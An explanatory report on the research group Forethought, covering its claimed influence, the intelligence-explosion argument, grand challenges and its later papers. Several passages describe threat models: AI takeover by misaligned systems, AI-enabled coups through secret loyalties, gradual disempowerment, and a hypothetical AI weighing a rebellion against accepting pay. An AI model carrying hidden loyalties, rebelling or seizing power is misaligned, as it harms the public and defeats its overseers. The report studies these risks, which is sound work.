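Forethought says the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours told it that its research was one of the main influences on a new ranking of the world's most pressing problems. The ranking puts extreme concentration of power second, a danger Forethought had studied in its work on AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. The change in the ranking is visible, but the claim about Forethought's influence is its own report of what 80,000 Hours said. The two organisations also have close ties, since MacAskill co-founded both and Effective Ventures UK housed both. Persuading 80,000 Hours is still worthwhile because its advice affects what many people work on, but it is much easier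 than persuading a government or a sceptical company.

Forethought says that its research has "fed into AI companies' plans" and that it advises staff at leading companies, and people outside the organisation have given these claims some support. Nanda wrote that the work on coups seemed to have been somewhat influential, and that important people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind thought highly of the team. Ethan Perez, an AI safety researcher, called Forethought one of the biggest influences on his research and said it had raised several areas that he and some of his collaborators had not considered or prioritised. These comments are good evidence that Forethought has changed what some researchers work on, but neither Nanda nor Perez identified in them a safeguard that a company adopted because of Forethought.

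Stefan Torges, Forethought's head of strategic initiatives, works with AI companies on ways to detect secret loyalties, which are hidden instructions or tendencies that make an AI system serve a particular person or group. He also develops policy proposals, and Forethought now helps think tanks draft legislation. This brings it closer to policymaking than the founders intended at launch, when they expected mainly to share ideas with specialists.

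The investment claim concerns the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund, a venture capital firm founded by Geoff Ralston, a former president of Y Combinator. Forethought says on the same page that its research "helped to catalyze" the fund and that it "led to the creation" of it. The first could mean that the research encouraged a plan Ralston already had, while the second suggests that the fund would not exist without the research. Only Ralston could say which is closer to the truth, and neither description addresses whether the fund has made AI safer.

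In autumn 2026, a Manifund commenter called Serhat objected to this way of measuring success, writing that publications, podcast views and influence within the same research community are not necessarily evidence that real-world risks have fallen. Given the millions raised, Serhat asked what independently verifiable outcomes would show that the research was working, and what findings would persuade Forethought that a major part of its agenda was wrong. Forethought had posted no reply below the comment.

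Forethought had already conceded some of the point to donors, calling itself a "high variance bet" and saying it was unclear how to make even a rough estimate of the value of its work. It also listed ways it might fail, such as choosing the wrong questions, producing good ideas that nobody acts on, or being too slow if AGI comes extremely soon. The list is candid, but it does not answer Serhat because it sets no result by which Forethought or its donors could recognise failure. Research on unprecedented events may never allow a direct measurement of risk, but Forethought could still name the company safeguards or laws it hopes to bring about and later report which were adopted. Its own records would still not be enough to establish its influence, because the people who adopted a measure would have to say whether they would have done the same without Forethought.

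## The case for research beyond alignment and how it has been tested

Forethought's agenda depends on the claims that AI will soon make technology advance much faster and that this will create important problems which alignment alone won't solve. MacAskill and Moorhouse argued for both in Forethought's launch paper, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

### A century of progress in a decade

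Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, but in early 2025 AI was improving much faster. The computing power used in the largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of about three each year. Improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools, added perhaps another threefold, according to an informal estimate from the AI company Anthropic. Multiplying these gives 4.5 × 3 × 3 = 40.5, though the paper uses the more cautious figure of more than 30-fold a year.

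That figure describes the quality of the best models. To estimate how much research AI could do, MacAskill and Moorhouse looked at the cost of running a model of fixed ability, which was falling about tenfold a year, and the supply of chips to run it, which was growing about 2.5-fold. The number of AI workers of that ability could therefore grow 25-fold a year, an increase of 2,400 per cent, or 600 times the growth rate of human research. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI does only a small share of the work. But once AI does as much research as all human researchers, the total will grow at close to the AI rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought AI would probably reach that point within two decades and could reach it well within one.

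They then asked how much research it would take to fit a century of progress into ten years. Doubling research effort doesn't double progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work and make the easy discoveries first. A standard model from growth economics includes both effects:

growth rate of technology = α*S*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>−β</sup>

Here *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and α is a constant. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ, which reflects duplication, at 0.75, and β, which reflects the growing difficulty of discoveries, at 2.4. For technology to advance ten times faster, research effort must first rise by a factor of 10<sup>1/0.75</sup>, or about 21.5. It must then grow by 40 per cent a year to keep up that pace, rising another 29-fold over the decade, for a total increase of about 620-fold. In the paper's conservative scenario, training runs stop growing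 and AI never speeds up its own improvement, yet AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold in a decade.

The margin is so large that errors in the growth figures hardly matter. A much more important question is whether extra thinking keeps producing extra progress when drug trials and physics experiments still take time. MacAskill and Moorhouse replied that mathematics and computer science need few physical experiments, that simulations could replace some experiments in other fields, and that AI could design the rest far better. They still expected a century of progress in a decade. But in a footnote they tried a model in which additional researchers become less and less useful because they have to wait for experiments. In that model, the same ten-million-fold increase makes technology grow by about 20 per cent a year, against the 15 per cent required, and that is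 before allowing for discoveries getting harder. They conceded that "the case no longer seems clear" under these assumptions.

Faster technological change would be hard to handle because people, elections and treaty negotiations would not speed up in the same way. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagined the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. In their scenario, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Decision-makers would have about as little time to think as if they lived through the century at its normal speed but were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

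### The grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse defined a grand challenge as a development whose handling changes the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of the difference in value between human extinction and an ideal civilisation. This includes many developments that fall short of an existential catastrophe, such as a technology that might let a totalitarian regime keep 1 per cent of all resources forever.

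Many people who expected superintelligence thought that only alignment mattered. They reasoned that if alignment failed, humanity would lose control and the other challenges would be irrelevant, and if it succeeded, superintelligent AI could solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse accepted this argument for some problems. They saw little value in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology or for technology that reshapes people's preferences, because both would probably arrive late. For most of the others, they thought the problem might arrive, or the best opportunity to deal with it might pass, before AI could help.

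| Challenge | Example | Why start early |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Misaligned systems take control | Problem arrives early |
| Destructive technology | Engineered pathogens, swarms of tiny drones | Problem arrives early |
| Damage to public reasoning | AI spreads persuasive falsehoods | Problem arrives early |
| Concentration of power | A leader replaces soldiers with loyal AI | Both |
| Value lock-in | A regime preserves its values in AI systems it can copy | Opportunity closes |
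| Digital minds | Companies create possibly conscious AI with no legal protection | Opportunity closes |
| Space governance | One country takes most of the resources beyond Earth | Opportunity closes |
| Competitive pressure | Countries that neglect safety overtake the rest | Opportunity closes |

The paper also includes the challenge of sharing the new wealth widely, and a category for developments that nobody has imagined yet.

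An agreement to share power is the clearest example of an opportunity that can be lost by waiting. While nobody knows who will build superintelligence first, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having everything. Once one of them has won, it no longer has that reason to share. Similarly, if a small group has already used AI to seize a country, nobody else can use superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the group controls it. Treaties also take years to negotiate and can last for decades. The last major agreement on outer space had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected new space agreements by around 2027.

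These cases show that early work could matter, but not that anyone knows how to do it. A promise to share power is worth little unless the winner has to keep it, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admitted that making it credible would be very hard.

### Whether neglected problems beat alignment

In his early 2024 plan, MacAskill argued that extra work on governing explosive growth would probably achieve more than extra work on alignment. He gave no figures, but thought the problem was about as important as alignment, not dramatically harder to make progress on, and much more neglected.

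His claim depends on how important, tractable and neglected the other challenges are, and on the chance of AI takeover. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that work on the other challenges is as important as alignment if humanity avoids takeover and has no value otherwise, that it is half as tractable, and that a tenth as many people do it. Suppose also that the value of an extra worker is inversely proportional to the number already in the field, which gives the smaller field a factor of 10. If *p* is the chance of takeover, an extra worker on the other challenges is worth (1 − *p*) × ½ × 10, or 5(1 − *p*), times as much as an extra worker on alignment. The extra worker is therefore more valuable on the other challenges only if *p* is below 80 per cent.

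In 2022 MacAskill put the chance of takeover this century at 3 per cent, which gives a ratio of 4.85. At 90 per cent the ratio is 0.5. The advantage could also disappear if the argument persuaded enough people to join the other field. If that field grew to half the size of alignment, the factor of 10 would fall to 2 and the ratio to 1 − *p*, so alignment would be the better choice at any level of risk.

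When the paper came out, a reader on the EA Forum objected that the risk of AI takeover made the other challenges moot. The reader put the probability of takeover at about 90 per cent and argued that nobody had shown that superintelligence could be aligned even in principle. On this view, the only way to survive is not to build superintelligence, and then most of the other challenges never arise. The reader also complained that the paper never mentions a pause or moratorium.

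Moorhouse agreed that anyone who thinks takeover is overwhelmingly likely should concentrate on preventing it, and called existing efforts "embarrassingly inadequate". But Moorhouse argued that a problem does not deserve all the effort just because failing to solve it would ruin everything else. A car crash on the way to a wedding would waste all the preparations, yet couples don't spend their whole budget on car safety. The reader replied that car crashes are rare, and thought a better comparison was a couple who will probably never be together because one of them is joining a mission to Mars. Half the engineers and scientists among the guests expect the mission to be fatal.

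Moorhouse also compared someone who puts the chance of takeover at 60 per cent with someone who puts it at 1 per cent. Preventing takeover is 60 times as important for the first person, while the other work is still about 40 per cent as important, because the first person puts the chance of no takeover at 40 per cent and the second at 99 per cent. Moorhouse thought this made the disagreement less sharp than it seemed. But the importance of preventing takeover relative to the other work is still about 150 times as high for the first person as for the second.

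This comparison also improves on the invented example, because it makes alignment more valuable as takeover becomes more likely. The ratio then becomes 5(1 − *p*)/*p*. The break-even point barely moves, to 83 per cent, but at a 3 per cent risk, work on the other challenges is about 160 times as valuable as work on alignment. Moorhouse and the reader could therefore each be right about what to work on, given their own estimates of the risk. They disagree mostly about those estimates, and the neglectedness argument doesn't show whose is right.

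Some work is useful on either view. MacAskill had pointed out that a guarantee of shared power would give rivals less reason to race and cut corners on safety. The paper also suggests ways to slow an intelligence explosion. One is to speed up algorithmic progress now, so that less remains to happen suddenly later. The reader called this reckless, since nobody knows at what point AI will start to improve itself. Forethought has since studied slowing down more directly. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Avi Parrack concludes that the US probably can, because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China.

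### Whether AI research is speeding up

On MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, a century of progress in a decade does not require AI to improve itself. Self-improvement would bring it sooner, though, and leave less time to prepare. They thought there was a roughly even chance that progress would keep accelerating once AI did the research, even without more chips. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the fuller case that March in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*

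*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains the model behind this debate. Let *A* now stand for the efficiency of AI software and *C* for computing power, so that the amount of AI research labour is *C* × *A*. In the growth model above, the speed of improvement is then proportional to *C*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>1+λ−β</sup>. If computing power stays fixed, growth becomes explosive when the exponent of *A* is greater than 1, which happens when λ is greater than β. Researchers usually write this condition as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/β. MacAskill and Moorhouse's values for the whole economy give an *r* of only about 0.3, so an explosion requires research on AI software to yield far higher returns than research in general.

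Eth and Davidson thought the evidence suggested that it could be. But the estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* fall on both sides of 1 and rely on poor measures of research effort and its results. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the most detailed study available was also inconclusive. MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate of an even chance is a fair summary of this evidence, but it mostly reflects how little anyone knows. Over a year later, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) still describes the evidence that an intelligence explosion is possible as preliminary, while calling for urgent preparation at the highest levels of government.

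Ord's own objection is that the usual model leaves out how long each round of improvement takes. He illustrates this with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, then do it again in one year because they now run twice as fast, then in six months, and so on. After four years they have made infinitely many improvements. But if every round takes at least a month, only a limited number fit into any period, and growth never becomes infinite, however much each round adds. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate for a while, settle into a fast but steady exponential, and then level off.

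He also shows that measurements over a limited range, even a reliable estimate of *r* today, cannot establish whether growth will run away, because that depends on what happens at every later level of ability. Still, his analysis weakens predictions of a mathematical singularity more than it weakens the case for preparing. He points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of AI progress every year. Eth and Davidson had already considered the time it takes to train new models and the computing power that experiments require, and thought there might be ways around both. In a later paper, Davidson argues that shortages of data would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

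More direct evidence has to come from inside the AI companies. In May 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported the conclusion about automated research in its February risk report. METR thought that a staff survey provided little evidence and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial speed-up before AI research is fully automated. METR has since published its own assessment of the acceleration at Anthropic as of October 2026.

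A company can automate much of its coding and gain little overall. Thomas Kwa notes that the rest of a researcher's work limits the benefit, though he is giving a personal view of Anthropic's gains, and others at METR dispute it. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and the other half cannot go any faster, even instant coding only doubles output.

Even a clear speed-up inside one AI company would be only partial evidence for MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario, which concerns all of science and technology. It also would not show that the process will sustain itself, which would require further improvements in AI to keep making research faster as the easier ones run out.

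### What Forethought went on to study

By late November 2026, Forethought listed 82 pieces of research, some of which propose specific responses to the paper's broad challenges. Anyone seizing power has always needed many people to cooperate, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI could replace them. Leaders might staff an army or government with AI loyal only to them, developers might build in secret loyalties, or a few officials might keep the most capable systems to themselves. The paper proposes safeguards such as auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties, giving several groups access to the best models, and having governments buy critical systems from more than one supplier. All of these could begin before superintelligence exists, so this part of the agenda best fits the argument for starting early.

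MacAskill's series *Better Futures* (2025) is much more abstract. It develops his view from 2022 that improving the futures in which humanity survives could matter as much as survival. He has also proposed aiming for "viatopia", a society on course for a nearly ideal future without having decided what that future is. This avoids committing everyone to one person's utopia, but it is hard to see how anyone could tell whether a society was on course without some idea of the destination.

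Work on AI character concerns how AI systems should behave when good principles conflict. MacAskill and Moorhouse gave the example of an AI that must obey both the US Constitution and the president, and receives an order that may be unconstitutional. Davidson has since collected hard cases of this kind. James Tillman argues that today's choices about AI character may persist in much more capable systems, because training data, company procedures, users' habits and public expectations make them hard to change. Tillman therefore wants companies to prepare ways to revise those choices.

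Forethought's research on space governance has tempered a claim in the launch paper. MacAskill and Moorhouse warned that the first country to exploit resources in space could come to dominate all others. Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Moorhouse later examined whether a first mover could prevent others from catching up. They estimated about an 85 per cent chance that growth in space would give the first mover a large lead from which others could recover, and only about a 5 per cent chance of a decisive advantage. These estimates are judgements about a situation with no precedent. But a 5 per cent chance of one country dominating the world could easily meet the launch paper's definition of a grand challenge.

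Forethought has also moved into alignment. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Elliott Thornley and MacAskill propose training AI systems to value each additional unit of resources less than the last. In an invented example, an AI can accept a guaranteed payment of 1 unit or attempt a rebellion with a 10 per cent chance of gaining 81. An AI that cares only about the average outcome will rebel, because rebellion yields 8.1 units on average. An AI that values resources by their square root will take the payment, because it values the payment at 1 and the rebellion at 0.9. Misaligned AI trained this way might therefore cooperate for modest pay. This helps only if the training works on systems whose other goals have gone wrong, and if the AI trusts people to pay. Owen Cotton-Barratt has also written about alignment, distinguishing the automation of experiments, of conceptual research and of the work of making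 particular systems safer.

The launch paper is also relevant to the staff's disagreement about gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human control. MacAskill and Moorhouse attribute it to competition, in which people hand over one function after another because AI performs it better. They warn that if each advance is modest, people may struggle to agree that anything serious is happening, which is hard to reconcile with one colleague's expectation that people would see the danger coming. They suggest choosing a trigger point in advance, such as the automation of half of machine-learning researchers' work. A similar trigger for the loss of human control would be harder to define, because people could remain formally in charge long after they had stopped making the decisions.
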